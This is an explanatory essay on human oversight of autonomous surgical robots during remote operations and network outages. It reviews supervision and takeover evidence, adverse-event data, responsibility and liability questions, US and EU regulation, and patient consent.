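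People may be better at emergencies than at delicate routine work. *Next in Surgical Data Science* describes a small simulation in which participants, from novices to experts, first cut through the membrane over a gallbladder and then dealt with a sudden bleed. All of them controlled the bleeding, which required them to change instruments and clip the vein with the direction of blood flow in mind. But only 7 of the 20 dissections left the gallbladder unharmed. An expert in keyhole surgery succeeded in all three attempts, while another expert surgeon needed a second attempt. The bleeding was simulated and perhaps too easy to control, so I treat this only as a hint that humans are most useful when something has obviously gone wrong.

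The result also shows that much depends on who is in control. In *Teleoperation Bottlenecks*, Varga and Haidegger asked five people to guide a loop along a wire with a da Vinci research robot, over a connection with a round-trip delay under 20 milliseconds. Performance still varied strongly with experience. They published no figures from this test, but cite other studies to argue that operators' skill and awareness now limit remote work more than the network does. *Surgical awareness and autonomy in robot-assisted surgery* (Penza, Koskinopoulou and colleagues, 2026) also links surgical injuries to surgeons' experience, awareness of the anatomy and speed of reaction.

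### Why watching is harder than operating

On 4 August 2026, Heather Agler, a deputy director in the FDA office that oversees surgical devices, gave a presentation on medical devices that make decisions for themselves. Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, lists six risks that autonomy may introduce:

- The machine makes an error before the user can interrupt it.
- The patient suffers harm, such as uncontrolled bleeding.
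- Users distrust the machine and reject it, which loses the benefit.
- The machine fails to adapt to unusual anatomy or an unexpected change in the patient.
- Clinicians defer to the machine even when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias.
- Users have less to do and lose track of the patient or the device.

The robot's possible failure to adapt is a reason to keep a human involved. But automation bias, lost awareness and errors that happen too fast for a person to respond are reasons to doubt that the human will help. Agler gives no rates for these problems, and also lists fewer human errors and better access to care as possible benefits. The list is therefore most useful as a set of things to test, and the presentation's remedies include testing how people use the device.

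In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour, as their attention faded. Supervising a robot that rarely makes a mistake would be a similar task.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested deference to machines in a simulated flight task in 1999. Participants who had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that it failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. Most participants in such experiments are students, and surgeons have far more training and more at stake, but there is no good reason to assume that surgeons wouldn't make the same mistakes.

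An experiment in Leipzig more closely resembled surgery. Fourteen medical students and newly qualified doctors drilled away bone behind the ear of an artificial skull, once by hand and once with a system that automatically stopped the drill at the edge of a safe area. Halfway through, the researchers interrupted them to test their awareness. Participants correctly answered an average of 1.0 out of 3 questions about the anatomy with the automatic stop, compared with 1.64 by hand. Three other measures of awareness, including how far the drill was from important structures, showed no clear difference, so the evidence for lost awareness is fairly weak even here.

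In the same experiment, participants injured a large vein in three of the 14 operations by hand and in none with the automatic stop. This favors automation, but the result is only suggestive, because three differences in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four. But the system often stopped the drill for technical reasons, such as a blocked view of its tracking camera, and the operation took 100 minutes instead of 64.

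In Leipzig, software monitored the human. This may be better than having a human monitor the machine, because a person doing that can get bored. The software also doesn't need the network, so a boundary around a major vessel would still work during an outage, whether the local surgeon or the robot was moving the instruments. This would only work if the software had the vessel's location, which is much easier to determine in bone than in soft tissue.

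A robot can reduce a surgeon's awareness even when the surgeon makes every movement. *Robotic Surgery from a Gynaecological Oncology Perspective* surveyed 152 surgeons and trainees in 35 countries, and 32% agreed that robotic surgery had harmed their awareness during operations compared with ordinary keyhole surgery. Respondents with more robotic experience were less likely to agree. The survey collected opinions and did not measure awareness, but the answers suggest that some remote surgeons already know less about the patient than the local team does before the connection fails.

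A clear example of failed supervision is a crash in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. The person behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road but had been looking at a phone. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), US investigators found that automation complacency, meaning too much trust in the machine, was a major factor. They recommended that manufacturers monitor drivers' attention, and some carmakers added sensors that detect a hand on the wheel. A surgical robot could similarly require someone to keep a foot on a pedal, but this would only show that the person was there, not that they were paying attention.

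The robot could instead ask for help when it is unsure, so that nobody has to watch it constantly. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) takes this approach with a da Vinci research robot. According to the paper, constant monitoring is a heavy burden and requires the supervisor to predict what the robot will do next. Responding to requests for help seems a better use of a local surgeon than constant watching, but the robot won't ask if it is confident but wrong.

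### How quickly people take back control

Pressing a stop button is the quickest way to intervene. The participants in Leipzig had to press a pedal whenever they heard a tone. They took 0.63 seconds when they had nothing else to do, 1.04 seconds when drilling by hand and 1.15 seconds when drilling with the automatic stop. At an illustrative speed of 10 mm a second, an instrument travels about 11 mm in 1.1 seconds. A supervisor would also first have to notice the robot's mistake, without a tone to signal it.

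Noticing an error can take much longer. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) recorded how people in an everyday setting reacted to a robot's errors, such as dropping a coffee capsule. They reacted to nearly all of the errors, after an average of 18.8 seconds. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, so many reactions were quick and a few were extremely slow. If the times followed a log-normal curve, which is common for reaction times, half of the reactions came within about 9 seconds and a third within 5.

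These people were not trained supervisors, and nobody's life depended on them, so surgeons should do better. But some surgical errors leave very little time to intervene. The robot that removed rabbits' appendixes cut with electric current for only three to five seconds per animal, and scissors can cut through a duct in about one second.

This affects the argument for supervised autonomy. The share of injuries that a supervisor prevents is

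share prevented = share noticed × share of those stopped in time

Suppose, as before, that a robot alone would seriously harm 5% of patients. To prevent four out of five of those injuries, a supervisor would have to notice, for example, 90% of the robot's mistakes and stop 89% of those in time. If they noticed 90% but stopped only a third of those in time, they would prevent 30% of the injuries, and 3.5% of patients would still be seriously harmed. Slower movements near important structures and a pause before every irreversible step would help.

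Taking over from the robot takes longer than stopping it. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) tested this with an industrial robot that tightens bolts. An experienced operator needed 3 to 10 seconds to get from stopping the robot to controlling it by hand, and completed the task in 19 of 20 trials. In the other trial, the robot collided with itself and the operator didn't notice. A surgeon already seated at a second console might be about as quick, but would then have to work out what the robot had done.

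Better measurements are available for driving. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, in which 26 people travelled at 70 mph in an automated car. The car prompted them to take over at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, while some of them were doing another task. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, in which time the car would have travelled 60 to 800 metres.

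Handover times probably vary widely in surgery too, which is a good reason not to design a handover around the average. The exact figures don't transfer, because the drivers were already in their seats, the car told them when to act, the situation was not critical, and they never had long to lose interest. A local surgeon may have to cross the room, and after a long operation would have much more to catch up on. But a surgical robot can usually hold still while the surgeon gets ready, which a car at 70 mph cannot do.

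One study, *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Takács, 2020), combined the two fields by having seven people drive a simulated car from a da Vinci console. They took their heads out of the display and typed a text message, then heard an alarm two seconds before they had to take over. Afterwards they answered questions about their surroundings. A driving study this small can't show how a surgeon would perform, but researchers could easily repeat the protocol with a surgical exercise. No published study appears to have timed surgeons taking over from an autonomous robot working on soft tissue.

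Surgeons have taken over from ROBODOC, however. *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty* explains that the surgeon has to press an emergency stop if something unexpected happens. Surgeons converted five of ROBODOC's first 100 knee replacements to manual surgery for technical reasons, according to *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty*.

Results were worse in a later series, in which surgeons abandoned the robot in 22 of 100 planned joint replacements. *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* breaks these down by stage: two during planning, five after the patient was under anaesthetic, five after the surgeon had exposed the joint and ten after the robot had begun to cut. Surgeons therefore had to take over in about one in nine of the 88 operations in which cutting began. *Robotic systems in total knee arthroplasty* reports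 abandonment rates of 1% to 22% across the literature.

These figures show that an autonomous surgical robot can often need a surgeon to take over, even halfway through a cut, but not that the surgeon was good at spotting its mistakes. None of these sources reports how long the takeovers took, or how often the surgeon detected the problem before the robot did. Knee replacement is also relatively easy to interrupt, because half-cut bone stays where it is.

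### What goes wrong when surgeons make every movement

If human control were enough to make surgery safe, surgeon-controlled robots would rarely harm anyone. The main source of data is MAUDE, the FDA's database of problems with medical devices. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, when surgeons in the United States performed about 1.75 million robotic operations. The reports included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries.

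This table shows four kinds of malfunction from the analysis. Some reports belong to more than one category.

| Problem | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot detected a fault and went into a safe mode | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Video failed or became blurred | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |
| An instrument moved, failed or switched on or off unintentionally | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
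| Pieces of an instrument fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |

The first two rows most closely resemble a lost connection. In most of those cases, the surgeon could no longer use the robot and finished the operation another way. About 5% of the reports in the two rows involved an injury or death. Nobody knows what would have happened without a surgeon in the room, but most patients whose operations had begun would have been left with an unfinished operation and a robot that didn't work.

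The third row covers cases in which a surgeon was supposed to be in control but the instrument moved in a way the surgeon did not intend. Some of these movements could not be stopped. About 95% of the reports describe no injury or death, but it is unclear from them whether this was because the surgeon reacted in time or because the instrument happened to be in a harmless place.

Human control also doesn't prevent human mistakes. Alemzadeh and colleagues examined the causes in a smaller set of reports. Fifteen patients died during the operation, five of them after accidental cuts or punctures. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* quotes a report of the kind of error that people fear from an autonomous robot: a surgeon misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery, after which the patient died.

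Some teams also handled emergencies badly. In one case, the robot had an unrecoverable fault, and the surgeon moved the camera by hand instead of converting. The operation became very long and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues list inexperience with emergencies and poor troubleshooting among the causes of serious events, which supports the rule that teams should rehearse the handover.

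Device malfunctions account for 62% of the injury reports in that smaller set, and mistakes by surgeons or staff for only 7%. Manufacturers and distributors filed 98% of these reports, and the other 2% were voluntary. Manufacturers and distributors are much more likely to hear about a broken instrument than about a surgeon who cut the wrong vessel, so the figures don't show that surgeons are much safer than machines.

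Many events never reach the MAUDE database. Individual hospitals reported malfunctions in an average of 3% of robotic operations, about six times the rate in MAUDE. They also reported that malfunctions led to conversion in 0.9% of operations, about 20 times the rate in MAUDE (780 conversions, or about 0.045%).

More recent data have the same problem. *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) found 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, when surgeons performed an estimated 15.9 million da Vinci operations. Per 100,000 operations, there were 55.2 reported injuries, 3.1 deaths and 21.8 conversions. The combined rate of injury and death is lower than Alemzadeh and colleagues' average of 83.4, but this could reflect safer surgery, different operations or changes in reporting.

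Even perfect reporting wouldn't show how many injuries human control prevents, because no one files a report when a surgeon sees a third tube and decides not to cut. There is also no comparable group of patients operated on by robots alone.

### Which jobs have evidence behind them

Surgeons operating the robot themselves is the form of human control with the most evidence. Surgeons have performed millions of robotic operations, and remote surgery did about as well as local surgery in a randomised trial. This evidence shows that surgeons can operate through a robot with a low rate of serious harm, although it doesn't establish the exact rate. Any autonomous system has to be judged against that record.

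The most relevant evidence for an outage comes from cases where a surgeon finished the operation when the robot couldn't. These include hundreds of conversions in the FDA reports, the abandoned ROBODOC operations and the Brazilian handover. Taking over in this way requires a surgeon in the building with the right skills and equipment, but not fast reactions or hours of perfect attention.

The idea that watching an autonomous robot makes surgery safer is mostly an assumption. It seems reasonable for slow, visible problems, such as a growing pool of blood, but doubtful for a wrong cut that takes a second. Nobody appears to have measured how many injuries a nurse, an anaesthetist or a local surgeon would prevent by watching such a robot operate on soft tissue.

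Requiring the surgeon to approve each step is also untested in this setting, but the argument for it is better. The robot waits, so the surgeon doesn't have to react quickly and can look at the duct before the robot cuts it. A surgeon who has approved 200 correct steps in a row may approve the next one without checking it carefully, so it would probably be best to require approval only for irreversible steps. During an outage, the local surgeon could approve these steps without having to operate the robot.

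Authorisation beforehand can prevent a robot from being used for unsuitable operations, but it can't stop a mistake once the robot has started. The main purpose of authorisation may be to establish who is responsible.

Researchers could measure the value of watching and approving by programming a robot to make dangerous mistakes at unpredictable moments while it operates on a realistic model, which would put no patients at risk. A nurse would watch in some sessions, and a surgeon would watch or approve steps in others. The mistakes would have to be rare, perhaps one in several hours, because a supervisor who expects an error every few minutes will stay alert. Researchers would report the share of injuries prevented and the number of times people stopped a robot that was doing the right thing.

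## Who is responsible for what the robot does while the connection is down

A surgeon who authorises a robot to act during an outage may be unable to stop what it does next. A hypothetical case shows how hard it can be to decide who is responsible.

A surgeon is removing a gallbladder from a patient 900 km away. Before the operation, the surgeon signed a form that allows the robot to clip and cut the cystic duct if the connection fails. After exposing what looked like the cystic duct, the surgeon begins to suspect that it is the main bile duct and stops to check. Then the connection fails. In the recordings used to train the software, surgeons who had got this far usually went on to clip, so the robot clips and cuts the duct. When the connection returns four minutes later, the surgeon sees that the robot has cut the main bile duct. The patient was stable and could have waited, but now needs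 major surgery to reconstruct the duct.

A nurse was standing by the stop button and saw nothing wrong. The local surgeon was on another floor and arrived a minute after the cut.

### What each party knew, controlled and agreed to

| Party | Knew | Controlled during the outage or beforehand | Agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote surgeon | That the anatomy looked wrong | Nothing once the connection failed | The fallback, in writing |
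| Local surgeon | That the operation was under way, but not how far it had got | How quickly to reach the room | Taking over in an emergency |
| Nurse | That the robot was working alone | The stop button | Stopping the robot if something looked wrong |
| Hospital | How far away the local surgeon would be | Staffing, training and whether to switch on the fallback | Using the robot as its instructions describe |
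| Manufacturer | How the software chooses its next step | The software's design and limits | Selling a reasonably safe product |
| Network provider | How often its lines fail | The line and its backup | A promised uptime |

Neither the remote surgeon nor the nurse looks very blameworthy. The surgeon could no longer act on the information that would have prevented the injury, and the nurse, who could have stopped the robot, didn't have that information. However, the surgeon could have voiced the doubt as soon as it arose, which would have given the people in the room a reason to stop the robot.

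The local surgeon's responsibility depends on the hospital's rules. If the hospital only required someone to be in the building, the local surgeon met that requirement by being there. The hospital chose that rule, and it also turned on a function that could make an irreversible cut in a patient who could have waited.

The manufacturer designed the fallback function. Its engineers knew, or should have found out, that the software predicts what surgeons usually do and cannot recognise when a surgeon has paused out of doubt. They could have made the robot stop before any irreversible step when the patient is stable. The manufacturer will probably reply that the surgeon approved the fallback, but that is a good defence only if it had told the surgeon about this weakness in the software.

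The network provider may not have caused the outage, since the two longer interruptions on record both began at the patient's hospital. Even if the provider's line did fail, a single four-minute outage in a year would still meet a guarantee of 99.999% uptime. Network contracts also commonly offer no more than a partial refund for lost service. The provider did not decide what the robot would do after the connection failed.

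In this case, the hospital and the manufacturer seem the most responsible, because they made the important decisions and had plenty of time to make them. But if the manufacturer had warned surgeons never to enable the fallback before identifying the duct, and the surgeon had signed anyway, much of the blame would shift to the surgeon.

### Explaining, paying and taking the blame

Responsibility here can mean accountability, liability or culpability, which O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues distinguish in *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence*.

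They use "accountability" to mean the ability to explain what the robot did. They suggest a recorder, like an aircraft's flight recorder, to store the robot's inputs, internal state and outputs. In the invented case, it would show which picture the robot acted on and when it began to cut. It might not show why the robot cut, because the internal state of a learned model can be as hard to interpret as the model itself.

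Under the law that O'Sullivan and colleagues describe, a robot cannot be liable for damages. The manufacturer pays if the robot was defective, the operator pays if they misused it or made a medical error, and whoever maintained or adjusted the robot pays if that work caused the failure.

Culpability means guilt, and only people can be guilty. A court can punish a surgeon who acted recklessly, but punishing a robot would achieve nothing.

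In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused. O'Sullivan and colleagues object that this could let the manufacturer escape liability. They also point out that a company, unlike an electronic person, has people behind it who are ultimately responsible. The idea has since lost support. When the Parliament proposed new liability rules in 2020, it started from the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

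### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody may be responsible for certain things a robot does. Andreas Matthias made the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and it runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour and control it.
2. A machine that learns from experience follows rules that nobody wrote, so its makers cannot fully predict what it will do.
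3. Its users cannot predict or control it fully either.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm it causes.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If such a weapon commits a war crime, the programmers can say they warned the army that it might choose the wrong target, and the commanding officer can say that the weapon chose the target. Nobody can meaningfully punish the weapon. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

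Sparrow's conclusion is harder to apply to surgery, although the manufacturer can easily take the place of the programmers and the surgeon that of the officer. A surgical robot is there to help the person it may harm, and that person can usually agree to the risk beforehand. A patient who would otherwise bleed to death could reasonably prefer that the robot continue, even if nobody could be blamed for what it does.

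O'Sullivan and colleagues reject Matthias's second step, at least for the robots of their time. A robot that gives 100 times the recommended dose of a drug is behaving abnormally, but giving drugs is its job, so its makers could have foreseen this kind of error. They compare this with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Some of its moves astonished experts, but everyone could predict that it would try to win. They also argue that a robot unpredictable enough to injure people is defective, and that its manufacturer is therefore liable.

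This is a good answer to the question of who pays, but it is less convincing about who is to blame. A court can find a product defective even if every engineer was careful. The AlphaGo example also supports Matthias's argument a little, because a particular move injures the patient, and nobody could predict the particular move AlphaGo would make.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that a technology should be judged by whether it distributes risk fairly, and that the public has a duty to regulate its design. Applied to surgery, their argument implies that nobody is at fault for a rare injury if regulators set an acceptable failure rate, the manufacturer tested the robot honestly and the robot met the standard. Such an injury is much like a known side effect of a drug, and the patient should still receive help and compensation.

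The invented case probably has no responsibility gap. The software did what surgeons usually do next, and engineers could easily have foreseen that this would sometimes be wrong. A gap would exist only if careful testing could not have revealed the failure and everyone had good reason to use the robot. That could happen, but after most accidents it would be sensible to look first for a bad decision that somebody made before the operation.

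### Blame without control

Another danger is that people will blame whoever was nearest. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with little real control absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, much more of the public criticism fell on the operators and pilots than on the systems they had to work with.

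The crash of the self-driving test car is another example. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, but US investigators also found that the software was not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, which was testing the car. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver deserved some of the blame, but a system that depended on someone watching an empty road for hours was always likely to fail in this way.

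In an operating room, the nurse by the stop button could easily become the crumple zone, the person blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. The hospital would have a document naming the nurse as the robot's supervisor and a video showing that the nurse didn't press the button. Yet a nurse has little chance of recognising in time that the robot is working on the wrong duct. The remote surgeon also risks being blamed, because the manufacturer's lawyers would look first for the form the surgeon signed.

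### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Article 36, a campaign group, wrote in 2013 that a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information, is not really in control. *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to surgery and excludes arrangements in which a human merely rubber-stamps what the robot does. The surgeon must have enough information and time to make an informed judgement, and be able to act on it.

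What this requires depends on how autonomous the robot is:

- When the surgeon makes every movement, the design of the robot already provides control.
- If the robot can correct or restrict the surgeon's movements, the surgeon must be able to override it.
- If the robot performs a task alone, the surgeon has to watch and be ready to step in. This is harder with soft tissue than with bone.
- If the robot proposes its own plan, the surgeon must understand the reasons for it and be able to compare it with the alternatives.

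These duties also help settle who is to blame afterwards. According to Ficuciello and colleagues, a surgeon might be responsible for harm caused by an autonomous robot if they supervised it badly and better supervision might have prevented the harm. A surgeon who can show they did everything required of them can reject the blame, which may then fall on someone else.

By this standard, nobody had meaningful control during the four minutes in the invented case. The remote surgeon had no information and could not intervene. The nurse had the power and time to intervene, but not the knowledge. The local surgeon could have had all three by staying in the room and following the operation.

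Ficuciello and colleagues also point out that one reason to automate very delicate surgery is to let less expert surgeons offer it, but perhaps only an expert can supervise the robot properly. This problem is worse in remote places, because a hospital without a surgeon most needs a robot that can continue alone but has nobody who could exercise meaningful control over it.

They do suggest an exception, which would let robots perform a few narrow emergency tasks without approval. They call this "restricted unconditional autonomy". If a blood vessel in the brain bursts, for example, a robot might one day stabilise the patient faster than a surgeon could approve each step. Pressing on a bleeding vessel during an outage could also fit this description, but cutting a duct in a stable patient could not, because the patient gains nothing from speed.

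### Answering for an authorisation

A surgeon who authorised the fallback beforehand may be responsible for a cut the robot makes, even without controlling the robot at the time. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to steer properly at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because they trace responsibility back to a time when the person did have control. It works only if the person could reasonably have foreseen what might follow.

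Doctors already give authorisations of this kind. Some implanted heart devices, which Agler gives as an example of autonomous medical devices, detect a dangerous rhythm and correct it by themselves. The cardiologist who programs such a device is not there when it delivers a shock, perhaps years later. The cardiologist is responsible for choosing suitable settings and checking the device, but not for a shock caused by a broken wire that no check would have found.

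A surgeon could be responsible for authorising a fallback if four conditions held. The manufacturer would have to tell the surgeon how the robot had performed when it took over interrupted operations, including its failures. The authorisation would have to name particular actions. The surgeon would have to be free to refuse without losing the operation or the job, and have a way to withdraw permission when the situation changed.

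The invented case fails on the last point. The form covered the whole operation, although the surgeon's opinion of the duct changed halfway through. It would be better if permission lapsed at each new stage unless the surgeon renewed it, and if the surgeon could cancel it at once with a pedal. The surgeon could then have pressed the pedal when they stopped to look at the duct, and the robot would have held still when the connection failed. If the surgeon had doubts but left the permission in place, it would be fair to hold them partly responsible for the cut.

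This also helps with a question O'Sullivan and colleagues raise about outages. If AI can take over, they ask, why have a human in the loop "other than to provide responsibility"? They add that if a human is needed to provide responsibility, perhaps nothing can justify removing the human.

The suggestion seems mistaken, because a human with no control cannot provide much responsibility. A recorder and the manufacturer's engineers can supply most of the explanation. Insurance can supply the compensation. Suppose that one remote operation in 200 ended with the robot alone, that 5% of those patients suffered serious harm, and that each received $500,000. All of these figures are invented, but the average cost per remote operation would be

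1/200 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $125

Guilt is the only part of responsibility that requires a human, and it should depend on whether someone did something wrong. The good reason to keep a person in the loop is that they might prevent an injury. Keeping someone there just to take the blame would create the moral crumple zone that Elish warns about.

The patient will still want a person to explain what happened, apologise and arrange the repair. The remote surgeon can promise to do that even if they were not controlling the robot.

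### Sharing liability across the team

According to Fong and colleagues, the consensus conference on remote surgery recommended that liability for bad outcomes "should be shared by all members of the team". The conference also said that remote surgeons may be liable because they directed the operation, even if they were not moving the instruments at the time. The remote surgeon could therefore be liable for what happens during an outage.

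Only 76% of the experts voted for the statement on liability, short of the conference's 80% threshold. Under the paper's method, a statement that fell short was to be modified during the session until the experts agreed, or excluded if they could not. The jury then met with the writing committee to discuss, modify or adopt each recommendation, and approved this one unanimously. That may be why it is on the final list, but the paper does not explain its inclusion. It also does not explain why the list includes the recommendation that hospitals use the document to judge whether they are ready, which drew 78%. The vote on liability was the lowest of all 21, which is a sign of disagreement among the experts.

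The word "shared" is also vague. If it means that each member pays a part, a scrub nurse could owe money for a decision made by a surgeon 900 km away. If it means that the patient can recover the whole amount from any one of them, the best-insured person will probably pay. The conference defined the team as the remote surgeon, a qualified practitioner at the patient's site, two nurses or technicians and whoever gives the anaesthetic, which leaves out the hospital, the manufacturer and the network provider.

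Elsewhere, the paper assigns responsibility more precisely. In a fully remote operation, the remote surgeon controls the robot and is responsible for the patient, while a separate practitioner handles emergencies. When two surgeons share control or the remote expert only advises, responsibility for the patient stays at the patient's site. Japan's guidelines also give the main responsibility to the local surgeon. Local responsibility seems better suited to outages, because the person responsible can still reach the patient.

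### What the law requires in the United States

The FDA decides whether a manufacturer may sell a surgical robot, but leaves compensation to the courts. On 24 September 2026 it published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit when they seek permission to sell one, according to its announcement list, *CDRH New* (2026). *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the 50-page draft covers subjects including system stability and latency, instrument control, wireless technology, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training. Several of these are relevant to a lost connection. The draft is not binding, and even final FDA guidance normally contains only recommendations.

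The text may still change. Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements and to answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that surgical robots are among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October.

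On 2 and 3 December 2026, the FDA held a public workshop on robots with autonomous or remote capabilities. The aim, according to FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), was to learn from the experience of manufacturers, clinicians, patients and others, to help the agency weigh benefits against risks. The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, but it is still gathering views, which suggests that it has not settled how to judge a robot that combines remote control with autonomy.

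Adding an autonomous fallback could subject a robot to stricter FDA review. Agler warns that a moderate-risk device may need premarket approval once it has autonomous functions. Premarket approval is the FDA's strictest review route and requires the manufacturer to show that the device is safe and effective.

Stricter review should protect patients, but it can also limit whom they can sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law bars many state-law claims about the safety of a device that has premarket approval. An injured patient can still sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's requirements. If the manufacturer followed them, the patient may be able to sue only the surgeon and the hospital. Clinicians could then take the blame even if the fault was in the software.

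A surgeon who authorised a robot to operate alone during an outage today would be in a weak position in court. The patient would normally have to show that a competent surgeon would have acted differently, and could point out that neither the consensus conference nor the Japan Surgical Society recommends doing this. Hospitals have some protection if the manufacturer hid a danger from them. In a 2017 case against Intuitive, the Washington State Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn the hospital that buys a surgical robot as well as the surgeon who uses it.

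### What the law requires in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for signs of failure, avoid trusting it too much, and override it. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

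AI that controls a surgical robot would generally count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because EU law requires an outside body to assess such devices. The Act's duties for high-risk AI in medical devices were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 August 2028. Under either date, no surgical robot has to meet these duties yet.

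The Act does not require the overseer to be the remote surgeon. A local surgeon who followed the operation and had a stop button could probably satisfy it during an outage. A nurse who could press the button but not tell when the robot had the wrong duct might meet the requirement on interruption but probably not the one on competence. A robot working with nobody qualified in the building would be very hard to reconcile with either article. The Act also leaves the manufacturer to work out how to halt the robot in a safe state, which may be impossible while a vessel is open.

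Europe's new Product Liability Directive affects compensation sooner. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the patient has shown that it is likely. The patient with the divided bile duct would therefore have a more promising claim in Europe than in the United States against a manufacturer whose robot had premarket approval.

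### What to tell the patient beforehand

Fong and colleagues recommend that consent for remote surgery cover how the remote set-up works, who is responsible for what, the risks from the network and equipment, the alternatives and the emergency plan. The team should also explain why it is operating remotely. Before the day of the operation, it should agree on everyone's responsibilities and tell the patient what they are.

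Patients need to be told more if the robot can continue on its own. Ficuciello and colleagues argue that they may need to know when a surgeon can override the robot, especially in the early years, when nobody has reliable statistics on how it behaves. If the surgeon cannot answer a patient's questions about the software, they suggest bringing in an engineer who can.

A form could contain these points, with the details filled in for each operation:

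- Your surgeon will operate from another city. This person will be the surgeon responsible for you here, and will be in this place during the operation.
- These are our reasons for operating remotely. You could instead travel to the surgeon, have a local surgeon operate, or choose this other treatment.
- The connection has failed in this many of our operations. The longest failure lasted this long.
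- If it fails, the robot will stop and the local surgeon will take over. You may then need a larger cut, a longer anaesthetic or a second operation.
- We ask your permission for the robot to do only these things by itself during a failure, such as opening its grip or pressing on a bleeding vessel. It will not cut or clip anything.
- The robot has taken over this many interrupted operations in patients and this many in animals. It caused serious harm in this many.
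- While it works alone, your remote surgeon may be unable to see you or stop it. This person in the room will watch it and can stop it.
- You can refuse this permission and still have the operation. We will then set the robot to stop and wait.
- The robot will keep a record of what it does, and you can ask us to explain it.
- If the robot injures you, this person will tell you what happened, and this organisation will arrange and pay for the treatment you need.
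- Signing this form does not take away your right to claim compensation for negligence.

Patients should sign separately to let the robot act alone, so that they don't agree to it by accident along with everything else. Some patients will reasonably refuse once the fallback is explained to them.

Most people will understand counts more easily than percentages. With the invented rates from the insurance example, the team could tell the patient that out of 4,000 people who have this operation, about 20 would have it finished by the robot alone, and about one of those 20 would suffer serious harm. If nobody has measured the rates, the team should state that on the form, because a patient can agree to an unknown risk only if they know it is unknown.

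A patient's signature also doesn't excuse a hospital that went without a local surgeon to save money, because most patients can't judge whether the staffing is adequate.

Doctors can generally treat an unconscious patient without consent when waiting would endanger the patient's life or health. That reasoning could cover a robot that presses on a bleeding vessel because no surgeon can arrive in time, but it would not cover letting the robot continue with a step that could wait until the patient woke up. Hospitals that treat unconscious patients remotely would have to decide in advance which actions the robot may take without consent, because the nurse at the stop button will have no time to work it out.
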